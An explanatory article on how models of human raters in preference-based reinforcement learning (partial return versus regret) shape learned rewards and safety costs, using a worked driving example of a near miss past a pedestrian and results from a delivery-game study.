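# How people judge whole trajectories, and what this does to learned safety signals

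## How a judgement of a whole sequence becomes a training signal

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a family of methods for training an AI system on people's judgements of its behaviour. In ordinary reinforcement learning, an engineer writes a formula that scores what the system does, and the system learns by trial and error to score well. In RLHF, people instead watch what the system did and rate it, or pick the better of two attempts, and an algorithm infers a scoring rule from their answers and uses it to train the system. OpenAI trained ChatGPT this way. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, traces the modern method to a 2017 paper by Paul Christiano and colleagues, in which people chose between clips of software agents playing Atari games.

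People tend to judge a stretch of behaviour as a whole, but training requires a number for each moment. If someone watches two ten-second drives and picks the second, the algorithm gets one either-or answer about twenty seconds of decisions. It then has to infer which moments led to that answer, and the result depends on whether the person is assumed to have added up the good and the bad, judged the driver's choices, or mostly remembered the worst moment. If the assumption is wrong, some moments get credit or blame that belongs to others. This is an obvious risk when a danger lasts only one second of the ten.

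### Steps, rewards and costs

Reinforcement learning divides time into steps. At each step, the agent (the system in training) observes a *state*, which is everything about the situation that affects what happens next. For a car, this would be its position and speed, the road, and the people near it. The agent takes an *action*, such as braking, and the world moves to a new state, partly because of the action and partly by chance. The full sequence of states and actions is a *trajectory*. A continuous part of a trajectory is a *segment*, or clip, and the person who judges it is the *rater*.

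A *reward* is a number that measures how good one step is. Sometimes a designer can write the rule for it directly. Lambert's example is a thermostat that gets +1 whenever the room is within two degrees of the target and 0 otherwise. Training then adjusts the agent's policy, its rule for choosing actions, to make the total reward over a trajectory as high as possible on average.

Reward describes only the present step, so the theory also needs the *state value*, which is the total reward an agent can expect from a state onward if it acts optimally. Two cars on a motorway may earn the same reward this second, but the one already in the lane for its exit has a higher state value than the one three lanes over.

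Designers have two ways to represent danger. They can put it into the reward, as a negative number, or they can keep a separate account of it. In the second case each step has a *cost*, a number for how unsafe it is, and the agent has to respect a limit on the total. Li, Ruan and Geng (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference*, set out the standard form, which (leaving aside the discounting of later steps) comes to this:

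maximise the expected sum of rewards, subject to: expected sum of costs ≤ d

Here d is the safety threshold. Separating cost from reward means that extra reward cannot make up for exceeding this threshold. In both arrangements, the term *safety signal* means anything an agent learns from ratings that marks a step as dangerous, whether a negative reward, a cost or a score for how likely the step is to break a rule.

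Learning safety judgements from people is useful when a fixed rule can't capture them. *TraCeS* (Low, Gong and Kumar, 2025) gives a driving example. A car may have to leave its lane briefly to avoid a pothole or an animal. Time spent out of lane is easy to measure, but no fixed penalty per second fits, because the same swerve can be fine at low speed and unacceptable at high speed on a clear road. A person watching the drive can still tell whether it stayed within acceptable bounds.

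### One verdict, many steps

Waymo, the driverless-car company, collects judgements of roughly this sort, and *WOD-E2E* (Xu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes the procedure. Trained raters look at a rare and awkward traffic situation with candidate paths for the car's next five seconds drawn into it. They choose three of the paths and score each from 0 to 10. A path starts with 10 points. The rater deducts 2 for a fault of safety, legality or reaction time and 1 for needless braking or inefficiency, and may deduct more when several faults coincide. Safety faults include near misses, dangerous moments that by luck did no harm.

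A path with a final score of 8 may therefore contain one near miss, one illegal turn, or a needless stop followed by a needless lane change. The score doesn't show which fault occurred or when. One team in Waymo's public challenge has already used a metric based on these scores as the reward for training its driving model.

Robot training can use even coarser signals. In *RL Token* (2026), a human supervisor marks the end of each attempt as a success (1) or a failure (0), and this is the only reward. *π∗0.6* (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2025) starts with the same kind of label for robots that fold laundry and make espresso, then uses a fixed rule to assign a reward to every step. Each step before the last gets −1, and the last step gets 0 after a success or a large negative number after a failure. A careless grab halfway through therefore gets the same −1 as a careful one, and distinguishing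 them requires a second network, which learns from many episodes to predict how far off success is.

Software agents built on language models raise the same difficulty, since their trajectories include user requests, reasoning, tool calls and the results of those calls. *Aligning Agents via Planning* (2026) tests whether automated judges can pick the better of two whole trajectories. Earlier benchmarks mostly tested judgements of single responses.

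*Credit assignment* is the task of tracing a verdict back to the steps responsible for it. Low and colleagues illustrate it with labels that only accept or reject. If a rater accepts the first 20 steps of a drive but rejects the first 40, the first violation lies somewhere in steps 21 to 40, and the labels don't narrow it further. *Redistribution-based Cost Inference Improves Sparse Safe Offline RL* (2026) defines a set of per-step costs as equivalent to the original label if they add up to that label. A cost of 1 spread over twenty steps meets this definition as well as a cost of 1 on the single bad step, so choosing between them requires another criterion.

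### From comparisons to rewards

The most common rating in this literature is a comparison, in which the rater sees two clips and says which is better. Li and colleagues point out that comparisons are cheaper to obtain than detailed expert demonstrations. Turning comparisons into a reward takes three steps.

First, the algorithm gives each clip a score, S₁ and S₂, which it computes from its current guess at the rewards.

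Second, it converts the two scores into a probability that the rater will prefer clip 1. The formula is the logistic function of the difference:

P(clip 1 preferred) = 1 / (1 + e^−(S₁ − S₂))

Equal scores give 50%, a lead of one point gives 73%, two points 88%, and three points 95%. The formula is a version of a model that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. They assumed that each item in a contest has a hidden strength p, and that item 1 beats item 2 with probability p₁ / (p₁ + p₂). Writing each strength as e^S yields the logistic curve. The curve never reaches 0 or 100%, so it allows for raters who misjudge or change their minds. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) gives the usual justification, which is that the rater perceives each score with random error and picks whichever looks larger. One particular distribution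 of errors leads to exactly this curve.

Third, the algorithm compares its probabilities with what raters actually chose and adjusts the rewards to reduce the mismatch. The measure of mismatch is the *cross-entropy loss*. For one comparison it is

loss = −[ y ln P + (1 − y) ln(1 − P) ]

where P is the probability above and y is 1 if the rater chose clip 1 and 0 if the rater chose clip 2. (*PrefMoE* (2026), which follows this recipe, also lets annotators declare a tie, with y = 0.5.) If the model put 88% on clip 1 and the rater did choose clip 1, the loss is about 0.13. If the rater chose clip 2, it is about 2.13. Minimising the total over all comparisons amounts to finding the rewards under which the choices that raters made were most probable.

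The same formula sets the size of each correction. Raising the chosen clip's score lowers the loss at a rate of one minus the probability the model had given to that choice, so a choice rated at 88% barely moves the scores (0.12), while one rated at 12% moves them much more (0.88). How this correction affects individual steps depends on how the algorithm combines them into a score. In the simplest case, the score is a plain sum and the algorithm can set the reward for each kind of step freely, so every step in the losing clip gets the same push downward, including the harmless ones. The bad steps end up with lower rewards than the rest only after many comparisons, because they keep appearing in clips that lose.

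Comparisons can rank clips from safer to more dangerous without fixing where the acceptable ones stop, which is a particular limitation for safety. As Lambert notes, only differences in score count, so adding the same constant to every score changes no probability. Li and colleagues follow earlier work in also asking raters to label each trajectory safe or unsafe. They treat the label as a comparison between the trajectory and an imaginary one that sits exactly on the threshold, with a total cost of zero on the learned scale. The probability that a rater calls a trajectory safe is then the logistic function of minus its total cost. When raters compare two trajectories, they are more likely to prefer the one with the lower total cost, so cost works like reward with the sign reversed. The same logistic model can therefore be used for both labels and comparisons.

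### Where the rater comes in

None of this settles how to compute the score. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022) point out in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* that the loss is under-specified until someone says how the probability of a preference depends on the rewards. This requires two assumptions. The first is about noise, and the shape and steepness of the curve express how reliably a rater picks the higher-scoring clip. Kaufmann and colleagues review several alternatives to the logistic curve, as well as a coefficient that makes it steeper for consistent raters and flatter for erratic ones. The second assumption is about what the rater is responding to, and it is expressed entirely in the score. It is the *rater model* (most papers say "preference model"), and it is a claim about psychology even when papers write it as algebra.

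Three ways of scoring a clip have serious support. Under partial return, the score is the sum of the rewards within the clip. Under regret, the score depends on how much expected reward the decisions gave up compared with the best ones available. The peak-end rule, which comes from research on how people remember experiences, bases the score on the most intense moment and the last one.

Partial return is the default. Knox and colleagues found it in nearly all the recent work they surveyed, and it remains in use in 2026, in *PrefMoE* and in *The Ethical Decision Head* (2026), a method for driverless cars. In the latter, annotators say which of two drives was more ethically appropriate, and the algorithm scores each drive by adding up the scores of its steps. People may not reach ethical verdicts this way. Kaufmann and colleagues also warn that the opening or closing seconds of a video may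 influence a rater disproportionately.

### Two drives past a pedestrian

A constructed example will make the differences between the rater models concrete. The numbers are invented and chosen to keep the sums easy.

A rater watches two ten-second clips of a car, with one step per second. In the fast clip, the car drives at full speed throughout and earns +1 per step for the progress it makes. At step 4 it passes close to a pedestrian, with a 10% chance of a collision that would take 100 off the reward, but no collision happens. In the slow clip, the car crawls throughout and earns +0.2 per step. Crawling is the best action at step 4, but it wastes time at every other step, where the road is clear and full speed would have been safe.

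The rater also reacts to each moment while watching. The *felt value* of a moment is how good or bad it seems to the rater, regardless of what comes of it. It is −6 at the close call and equals the reward everywhere else.

| | Steps 1–3, each | Step 4 | Steps 5–10, each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast clip: reward received | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| Fast clip: average reward for that action | +1 | −9 | +1 |
| Fast clip: felt value | +1 | −6 | +1 |
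| Slow clip: all three | +0.2 | +0.2 | +0.2 |
| Average reward for the best action available | +1 | +0.2 | +1 |

The −9 is the average value of racing past the pedestrian, counting both the times it goes well and the times it does not. It equals the +1 for progress minus a tenth of 100. The rater's −6 is a reaction to one close call, so there is no reason for the two numbers to agree.

Two further stipulations keep the example clean. Both clips start in equally good states and end in equally good states, so neither car is better placed for whatever comes next. And a collision would not end the drive. (This is unrealistic, but it means that a crash costs 100 and nothing more, and that every clip runs to ten steps.)

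Under the true odds, the best policy is to slow down at step 4, for a reward of +0.2, and drive at full speed the rest of the way. An agent trained on ratings relies on learned rewards instead, so it will race past the pedestrian if the reward it has learned for racing is higher than the one for slowing down. Those rewards come from a rater who has watched two drives in which nobody got hurt and must say which was better. What penalty will the agent learn from that comparison for the one second it spends racing past the pedestrian?

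## The view that raters add up what happened

Under partial return, a clip's score is the sum of its rewards. The fast drive totals 10 and the slow drive totals 2, and on the logistic curve that eight-point lead gives the fast drive a 0.9997 probability of being picked. The close call doesn't lower the fast drive's total, because nobody got hurt and the car received its usual +1 for that second. The agent therefore learns no penalty for the close call from this comparison. When the rater picks the fast clip, the correction raises the reward for every step in it, including racing past the pedestrian.

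Most researchers in the field use this model anyway, and they have some good reasons.

### A default since 2017

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) made partial return standard in deep reinforcement learning, where large neural networks choose the actions. Earlier researchers had asked people to compare whole trajectories in small problems. Christiano and colleagues cut the trajectories into clips of one to two seconds, and contractors could compare a pair in three to five seconds. This gave them about a hundred times as many comparisons as the earlier work for less than ten times the human effort.

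About 700 comparisons per task were enough to train simulated robots nearly as well as the true reward did. Training on Atari games took 5,500 comparisons and worked less well. On Qbert, for example, the agent trained on human ratings never got past the first level. A simulated one-legged robot learned to do backflips from 900 comparisons, collected in less than an hour, without anyone having to write a formula for a backflip.

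Christiano and colleagues treated the sum as a modelling choice. They noted that it assumes the rater is indifferent to when things happen within a clip, and that weighting moments by time would also have been reasonable. With clips this short, the choice probably matters less than it would for a ten-second drive, since the rater has little time to forget the beginning or let the ending dominate the judgment.

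Researchers in 2025 and 2026 have mostly continued to model raters as comparing clips by total reward. *Search-Based Credit Assignment for Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) says most methods do this, and *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences* (2026) calls it common. *UBP2* (2026) and *PrefO2O* (2026) both score clips this way. In *SP3O*, Assmus, Zhang and Ying (2026) accept that the approach has worked in practice, but they add an estimate of the reward after the clip ends. Instead of total reward, *PAWS* (2026) uses a fitted advantage function, which in standard usage measures how much better an action is than the policy's usual behaviour in the same state.

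### What a sum makes easy

A sum is easy to fit because the algorithm can score a clip by adding up its current estimates of the reward at each step, whereas regret also requires an estimate of what an optimal agent would have achieved. Fitting a sum produces a reward for every step, which any standard reinforcement learning algorithm can use. Raters also have to judge only what is on the screen. Assmus and colleagues object that regret assumes raters know what optimal behaviour looks like.

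If scores really are sums, they also solve much of the credit assignment problem. *Reinforcement Learning with Trajectory Feedback* (Efroni, Merlis and Mannor, 2020) studies an agent that receives one score per trajectory, equal to the total of the trajectory's rewards. Each score then gives an equation for the unknown rewards. Suppose that drives with nine seconds of clear road and one second of racing past a pedestrian score 0 on average, and that drives with eight seconds of clear road and two of racing past a pedestrian score −10. The only rewards that fit both averages are +1 for a second of clear road and −9 for a second of racing past a pedestrian, so the agent can work out which seconds were bad without a rater marking them.

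Real scores vary by chance, so Efroni and colleagues use least squares, which finds the rewards whose totals come closest to the observed scores. They prove that an agent that uses this estimate falls short of the best policy by a total that grows only with the square root of the number of episodes, so the average shortfall per episode shrinks towards zero. The method needs drives with different mixtures of steps. If every drive had nine clear seconds and one dangerous second, every equation would be the same, and a low score could be attributed to either kind of second.

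Even someone who believes that raters judge decisions can use the sum in some cases. Knox and colleagues show that partial return and regret give identical probabilities when three conditions hold:

- both clips start in the same state;
- both end in terminal states, where the task is over and no more reward can follow;
- transitions are deterministic, meaning that chance plays no part in what an action leads to.

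Without chance, a clip's regret is the value of its first state, minus the rewards in the clip, minus the value of its last state. If two clips start in the same state and run to the end of the task, the first term is the same for both and the last is zero, so their regrets differ only if their total rewards do. A clip with three more points of reward has three fewer points of regret. Two complete answers from a language model to the same prompt meet these conditions, if each step adds a word and nothing else intervenes, but two clips cut from the middle of different drives don't.

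### Whether moments ought to be added

Another argument for the sum comes from the study of well-being. Kahneman, Wakker and Sarin (1997), in *Back to Bentham?*, ask how good or bad an extended experience is in total, given a record of how each moment felt. A medical procedure is one of their examples. They propose three conditions:

- adding a stretch that feels neither good nor bad leaves the total unchanged;
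- making a moment better never makes the total worse;
- replacing one part with a better part improves the whole, whatever comes before or after it.

They prove that these conditions hold exactly when the total ranks experiences by adding up the value of their moments over time. The moment ratings may have to be rescaled first, unless raising two experiences by the same amount for the same length of time never changes their ranking. Because the values are added, the order of the moments makes no difference. Christiano and colleagues built the same indifference to order into their formula.

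The third condition is the most disputable. A strenuous walk is more appealing after a morning at a computer than after a morning of tennis, so the value of one part seems to depend on another. Kahneman and colleagues reply that the record should reflect how the walk feels after tennis, in which case the numbers already include the interaction. *Back to Kahneman* (2024) questions how often this is possible, because the record has to capture everything relevant about each moment and the experience has to be independent of any other it might be combined with. Few experiences may meet both requirements.

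A reward designer can reply similarly by including recent history in the state. Christiano and colleagues did this to a small extent for the Atari games, where the reward depended on the last four observations. A second swerve could then lower the total more than the first, and the total would still be a sum.

The argument is about how people should value an experience, though, while a learning algorithm has to model how raters actually reach their verdicts. Kahneman and colleagues report experiments in which people's later judgements did not follow the rule. Their theory is also about the person having the experience, so applying it to someone watching a car is a further step.

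If the rater in the driving example adds up felt values instead of rewards, the fast clip's nine pleasant seconds count for 1 each and its close call for −6. Its total is 3, against 2 for the slow clip, and the probability of choosing it falls from above 0.999 to 0.73. The pleasant seconds still outweigh the close call, which would have to feel worse than −7 before the slow clip became the likelier choice. The close call matters even less in longer clips. With ten more seconds of clear road in each, the totals become 13 and 4, and the fast clip is again almost certain to be chosen.

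### What ratings leave out even if raters add

A rater model is *identifiable* if unlimited ratings would reveal a reward with the same optimal behaviour as the rater's own. Knox and colleagues prove that partial return can fail this test in three situations, even when raters add up rewards exactly as the model assumes.

#### Ratings without noise

In the first example, raters always choose the clip with the higher total. Knox and colleagues imagine an agent choosing between a safe option that always gives 0 and a risky one that wins half the time and loses 10 the other half. If the win is worth 11, the risky option averages +0.5 and is the better choice. If the win is worth 9, it averages −0.5 and the safe option is better. In both cases, a rater who compares single outcomes ranks the win above the safe result and the safe result above the loss, so the ratings are identical even though the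 best policies are opposite.

The same thing can happen with the pedestrian. Suppose raters see only the one second in which the car passes, and always rank a lucky pass first, slowing down second and a collision last. They would give this ranking whether a collision took 5 or 100 off the reward. If it takes off 5, racing past averages +0.5, which is better than the +0.2 for slowing down. If it takes off 100, racing past averages −9, and slowing down is better. The ratings therefore show that a collision is bad, but not whether it is bad enough to justify slowing down.

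Defenders reply that real ratings are noisy, and that the missing information can be recovered from the noise. Under the logistic curve, raters disagree more often when two clips are close in value, so the rate of disagreement shows how far apart the clips are. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) show in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* that, with logistic noise and unlimited comparisons between clips of every kind, the ratings determine the reward of every step that can occur. Noiseless ratings would reveal only the order of the clips.

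Skalse and colleagues also warn that the result relies heavily on unlimited data and on the precise form of the noise. In the gamble, for example, a rater who follows the curve would choose the safe result over a win of 11 about once in 60,000 comparisons, and over a win of 9 about once in 8,100. Telling these rates apart takes tens of thousands of ratings. Christiano and colleagues also assumed that raters answer at random 10% of the time, since people make mistakes even on easy comparisons. The two rates then become 5.002% and 5.011%, and telling them apart would take millions of ratings.

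The reply works much better when the clips are close in reward. If all the rewards in the gamble were a tenth as large, raters would choose the win 75% of the time in one case and 71% in the other, and several thousand ratings would be more than enough to tell the two cases apart. But raters tend to agree on the outcomes that matter most for safety. Knox and colleagues call dependence on such a specific form of noise "an undesirable crutch".

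#### Tasks that can end early

Noise doesn't help with the second failure, which arises in tasks of variable length. Suppose an agent in a maze gets −1 for every step until it reaches the exit, so its best policy is to leave quickly. If we add 2 to every reward, each step earns +1 and the best policy is to wander forever. But when a rater compares two three-step clips from inside the maze, the change adds 6 to both totals and cancels out, so collecting more comparisons like this can't reveal it.

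The usual solution is to give every attempt the same length, so that adding a constant raises the total for every policy equally. In 2017, Christiano and colleagues kept the episode running when a simulated robot fell over, and applied a penalty where the original task would have stopped. Their stated reason was that an early ending gives the agent a hint about the task, but Knox and colleagues suspect that the weakness of partial return partly explains why fixed-length episodes are so common.

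Fixed-length trajectories don't suit tasks that can end early, as a drive may after a crash. If the learned rewards for ordinary driving are negative, crashing becomes a way to stop accumulating negative reward. The driving example avoids this problem only by assuming that a collision doesn't end the drive.

Comparing clips of different lengths also solves this problem, because an added constant then no longer cancels. Knox and colleagues used a game in which a van makes deliveries on a grid, and added pairs of clips that ended at different times and pairs in which only one clip reached an ending. Agents trained under partial return on people's ratings did worse than agents that moved at random before these pairs were added, but came close to the best possible result with the full set of ratings.

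#### Clips of a single step

The third failure concerns the *discount factor*, a number γ between 0 and 1 that sets how much later rewards count. A reward t steps away counts for γ^t of its full value. Suppose an agent can have 1 point now or 2 points three steps later. With γ = 0.9 the later reward is worth 1.46 and the agent should wait, but with γ = 0.7 it is worth 0.69 and the agent should take the point now. A one-step clip contains no later rewards, so its rating is the same for every γ, and we can't tell from it which γ the rater has in mind.

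Knox and colleagues point out that the best-known form of language-model training treats a whole reply as one step. This loses nothing if the conversation ends with that reply, because there are no later steps to discount, but it matters when a reply affects later turns. In practice, engineers choose the discount factor, and Skalse and colleagues likewise take it as given in their proofs. This failure is therefore the easiest of the three to tolerate, provided the engineers' choice matches the rater's.

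None of these remedies helps if raters aren't adding up rewards, and people's choices in the delivery game fit regret better than they fit the sum of rewards.

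## The view that raters judge the decisions

Knox and colleagues propose that raters compare clips by how well the agent chose, rather than by partial return, the total reward in each clip. They give two cases where total reward is a poor guide to what people prefer. In chess, every move before the last earns zero reward, so a clip of a brilliant attack and an equally long clip of a blunder get equal scores, and a rater going by partial return should pick between them at random. Buying a lottery ticket that happens to win scores very well, although buying lottery tickets is a bad policy.

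### From one step to a whole clip

Their model requires one new quantity. The *action value* is the total reward an agent can expect if it takes a particular action now and acts optimally afterwards. The state value is what it can expect if it acts optimally from the start, so the difference between them is the price of the action:

regret of a step = state value − action value

The best action has zero regret, and any worse action has positive regret. Regret is calculated from averages over all possible outcomes, so someone who buys a lottery ticket has the same regret whether the ticket wins or loses.

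A clip's regret is the sum of the regrets of its steps. Less regret is better, so a clip's score in the logistic formula is the negative of its regret.

The sum becomes simpler when chance plays no part. Each action then leads to one known reward r and one known next state, so its action value is r plus the value V of that next state. The regret of step t is V(sₜ) − rₜ − V(sₜ₊₁). When we add up the steps, each state in the middle of the clip appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, and cancels. For a clip of any length, this leaves

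regret = V(first state) − total reward − V(last state)

Partial return counts only the rewards within a segment. Regret also accounts for the states where the segment starts and ends.

Knox and colleagues illustrate the difference with two clips of a car near a brick wall. In the first, the car starts out safe but drives toward the wall at high speed, and the clip stops just before the crash. In the second, the car starts out about to crash but escapes with a scrape. Partial return favours the first clip because it ends before the crash, while the second includes a penalty for the scrape.

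Regret reverses this. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a safe position is worth 0, a scrape gives a reward of −5 and a crash gives −100. The first car goes from a position worth 0 to one worth −100 and collects no reward on the way, so its regret is 0 − 0 + 100 = 100. The second car starts in a position worth −5, because a scrape is the best outcome still possible. It receives the −5 and ends in a position worth 0, so its regret is −5 + 5 − 0 = 0. Knox and colleagues suspect that most of their readers would also prefer the second clip.

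### Regret in the two drives

In the pedestrian example, both cars are equally well placed after every step, so the regret of a step is the average reward for the best action minus the average reward for the action taken. The fast car chooses the best action everywhere except at step 4, where racing past averages −9 and slowing down earns +0.2, so its total regret is 9.2. The slow car chooses the best action at step 4 but loses 0.8 at each of the other nine steps, for a total regret of 7.2. Because the slow clip has 2 less regret, the rater prefers it with probability 0.88, whereas under partial return the rater was almost certain to prefer the fast clip.

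The close call now counts even though nobody got hurt, and all of the fast clip's regret comes from that one second. But regret is still a sum, so small faults add up. With three more seconds of clear road in each clip, the slow car's regret rises to 9.6 and the rater becomes more likely to choose the fast clip. With ten more seconds, it rises to 15.2 and the rater picks the fast clip 99.8% of the time. So a rater who judges decisions won't always choose the safer drive. This needn't mislead an algorithm that also assumes regret, because it can attribute the rater's choice to all the crawling in the slow clip.

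### Why regret is identifiable

Knox and colleagues prove that the regret model is identifiable, provided the ratings cover every possible pair of clips. Their proof starts from two facts: regret can't fall below zero, and a clip has zero regret exactly when every action in it is optimal. Clips with zero regret therefore tie for first place, and raters prefer them to any other clip more than half the time, so unlimited ratings are enough to identify them. Any reward that reproduces the ratings must give the same clips zero regret, so it must make the same actions optimal in every state.

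The argument assumes very little about noise. Raters must pick the clip with less regret more than half the time and split evenly on ties, but the exact shape of the curve doesn't matter, and they may be perfectly consistent. In the earlier gamble between a safe 0 and a risky option that could lose 10, a rater who judges decisions ranks the win and the loss equally, since the choice was the same. This rater prefers both to the safe option if the win is worth 11, but prefers the safe option to both if the win is worth 9, so the ratings differ even without noise.

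The same holds for the one second in which the car passes the pedestrian. The rater ranks slowing down above a lucky pass if the penalty for a collision is 100, but below it if the penalty is 5. Regret also avoids the other two failures of partial return. Adding a constant to every reward in the maze changes which actions are optimal, so it changes the regrets and therefore the ratings. The discount factor affects the regret of even a single step, because action values include later rewards.

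Knox and colleagues also simulated gambles of this kind. In one set of ten grids, an agent could enter a cell that gave a reward of 100 or a penalty of 1,000 with equal probability, or go to a safe cell with a reward of 50. Each model learned from 3,000 comparisons by simulated raters who followed that model. With perfectly consistent raters, regret led to a near-optimal policy in all ten grids and partial return in none. With noisy raters, partial return also succeeded in all ten, which supports the defence that noise carries information. But in another set, where the cell gave a reward of 1,000 or a penalty of 50, partial return failed in every grid with both kinds of rater.

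The theorem guarantees the right optimal behaviour in the environment the clips came from, but the learned penalties may still have the wrong size, which could matter if the agent later drove somewhere with a different risk of collision. The theorem also assumes that people judge by regret, which only an experiment can test.

### What people chose in the delivery game

In the delivery game, a van moves one square at a time on a ten-by-ten grid. Each move subtracts 1 point on ordinary road and 2 on brick. Coins add 1, roadblocks subtract 1, reaching the destination adds 50, and hitting a sheep subtracts 50. The game ends when the van reaches the destination or hits a sheep. The van's moves are deterministic.

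Knox and colleagues recruited online workers and taught them these rewards as sums of money. The workers drove the van on practice maps and then twice on the real one. Each then compared 40 to 50 pairs of clips, most of them three moves long, and could answer left, right, same or "can't tell". The analysis left out the "can't tell" answers. Knox and colleagues removed 58 of the 143 workers for doing too badly on a test of the rules. They removed another 35 who at least once preferred hitting a sheep to not hitting one, which they took as a sign of confusion or inattention. The remaining 50 people gave 1,812 preferences. Since two in five of those who passed the test failed the sheep check, this was an unusually careful group of raters.

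The researchers then measured how well each rater model predicted the choices, using cross-entropy loss on held-out ratings, where lower is better. They used the true rewards and fitted only their overall scale.

| Rater model | Loss |
|---|---|
| Guessing (50% for every choice) | 0.69 |
| Partial return | 0.62 |
| Regret | 0.57 |
| Start value, total reward and end value, each with a fitted weight | 0.55 |

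A model that gave a 57% probability to every choice people made would have a loss of about 0.57, and one that gave 54% would have a loss of about 0.62. The regret model clearly does better, but neither model predicts individual choices well. Knox and colleagues chose many of the pairs because the two models disagree on them. This is a good way to tell the models apart, but the gap could be different for an ordinary sample of clips.

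People's preferences depended on more than total reward. Among pairs of clips with the same difference in total reward, people still tended to prefer the clip in which the van's prospects had improved more, with a correlation of about 0.3. With the weight on total reward set to 1, the fitted weights were 0.94 on the last state's value and −0.53 on the first state's value. Regret would require 1 and −1, and partial return would require zero for both. People therefore counted where the van ended up almost as much as regret requires, but counted where it began only about half as much.

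A later study by some of the same researchers, *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, 2025), found the same ordering. It tested ways of steering raters towards a chosen preference model, and each experiment included a control group that got no steering. In four of these groups, the rule "pick the clip with less regret" matched between 56% and 73% of choices, and "pick the clip with more total reward" matched between 49% and 60%. The regret rule matched more choices in all four, including one that rated a spaceship game with different rewards, but three of the groups had only nine or ten people.

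Better predictions also led to better agents, mostly when ratings were scarce. Knox and colleagues divided the 1,812 preferences into smaller sets and trained an agent on each with the regret model and the partial return model. With about 180 ratings or more, both models always produced near-optimal agents, and the regret agents nearly always scored slightly higher. With 18 to 90 ratings, the regret model produced near-optimal agents more often. The difference in scores was statistically significant except at the smallest set size. On the ratings that lacked clips of different lengths, the partial return agent did worse than random movement, while the regret agent scored 0.999 on a scale where 1 is optimal.

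The learned rewards also carried over to 100 new maps. The two models did about equally well on them with several training set sizes, including the largest. With about 90 or 360 ratings, the partial return model fell short of near-optimal play roughly twice as often as the other.

It is unclear how much of this applies to people watching a car. The experimenters had taught the subjects exactly what everything in the game was worth, and the clips were only three moves long, so there was little to forget. Knox and colleagues didn't test the peak-end rule, and their data could hardly rule it out, since hitting a sheep ends the game and so is both the worst moment of the clip and the last. Most importantly for safety, the game has no near misses, because nothing in it happens by chance and a van that doesn't hit the sheep was never going to.

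### Learning a policy without a reward

Regret also takes a lot of computation. Whenever the algorithm updates its estimate of the rewards, the optimal behaviour may change, along with every state value and action value. Knox and colleagues approximated regret by preparing 70 policies in advance and working out how much brick, how many coins and so on each would encounter from every position. The value of a policy under any estimated reward is then a weighted sum of these amounts, and the best of the 70 is treated as optimal. This works for a game with six kinds of reward, but it is harder to know which policies to prepare for a car in traffic.

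*Contrastive Preference Learning* (2023) describes a way around the problem. It uses a version of reinforcement learning, called maximum entropy, in which the agent also gets credit for keeping its choices partly random. In this setting an action's advantage, which is its regret with the sign reversed, is proportional to the logarithm of the probability that the optimal policy takes that action. The algorithm can therefore score a clip by adding up the log-probabilities of its actions under the policy it is training:

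score of a clip = α × sum of ln π(action | state)

Here π is the policy and α is a constant that sets how random it is. Fitting this score to the comparisons raises the probability of the actions in preferred clips relative to those in rejected ones. The algorithm never has to learn a reward or run reinforcement learning afterwards. (A related shortcut, treating learned advantages as if they were rewards, can happen by accident when an algorithm assumes partial return.)

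An agent trained this way learns to take the dangerous action rarely, without an explicit penalty for danger. If racing past the pedestrian and slowing down were the only options and α were 1, a gap of 9.2 in action value would mean the agent races past about once in 10,000 encounters. *Offline Safe Policy Optimization From Heterogeneous Feedback* (2025) builds on the method to train safe agents from a fixed set of recorded data. In its version, the score depends on how much more likely the new policy is than a reference policy to take each action.

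### Judging outcomes and prospects

Where chance plays a part, the formula with the first and last states no longer gives the regret, because the total reward and the last state include the agent's luck. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues therefore treat the formula, with its sign reversed, as a separate rater model called the *change in expected return*:

change in expected return = total reward + V(last state) − V(first state)

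The paper illustrates the difference between regret and the change in expected return by adding tunnels to the game. A van that enters a tunnel comes out of another one at random, and one of the exits has a sheep on it. If the van enters when it shouldn't but happens to come out right next to its destination, the change in expected return is high, while regret still counts the decision to enter as a bad one.

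In the two drives, an optimal driver would expect a return of 9.2 over the ten steps, from nine seconds at full speed and one of slowing down. The fast car received 10, so its change in expected return is +0.8. It did better than an optimal driver could expect because it took a risk and nothing went wrong. The slow car received 2, for a change of −7.2. The fast car leads by 8 points, as it did under partial return, and its near miss again does not lower its score.

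A rater who judges by change in expected return would still reject the car speeding towards the brick wall, because the clip ends in a very bad state, with the crash still ahead. But a danger that has passed without harm doesn't affect this score. The 1,812 preferences fit regret and change in expected return equally well, because the two are equivalent when chance plays no part. The preferences show that people care about where an agent is heading, but not whether they would penalise the close call. Knox and colleagues suspect that people can judge either by decisions or by outcomes, depending on their training and how the question is put. Psychologists' work on outcome bias, the tendency to judge a decision by how it turned out, bears on which is more common.

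### What the rater has to know

Judging by regret requires raters to recognise optimal behaviour, which they can't do in many tasks. Marklund and Van Roy (2024), in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, note that one reason to build AI systems is to help people with decisions they can't make well themselves.

Knox and colleagues accept that the assumption is weaker where raters lack expertise. They point out that imitation learning, in which an agent copies human demonstrations, often makes a similar assumption, that the demonstrations are close to optimal. They also designed the delivery game so that bad moves would be easy to spot but the best move hard to find from most positions. Regret still predicted people's choices better than partial return did.

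This is a good reply if raters make scattered mistakes, which the noise in the model can account for, but it is less convincing if they all make the same one. Suppose the rater of the two drives believes that racing past the pedestrian carries a 1% risk of collision instead of 10%. Racing past then seems to average 0, its apparent regret is only 0.2, and the rater picks the fast clip 99.9% of the time. Any rater who puts the risk below 8% will favour the fast clip. Someone who has just watched the car get past safely might well put it that low, and an algorithm that uses the true odds would then infer that the rater doesn't much mind collisions.

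Marklund and Van Roy show how this happens with a robot looking for treasure on a grid. In one clip the robot moves left, away from the treasure, and in another it moves right, towards the treasure. A rater prefers the first clip because they wrongly believe that a robot leaving the grid on the left comes back on the right, which would make moving left a shortcut. An algorithm that assumes raters judge by regret, and that uses the real map, can only explain this choice by inferring that the rater wants the robot on the left, so it wrongly assigns a reward there.

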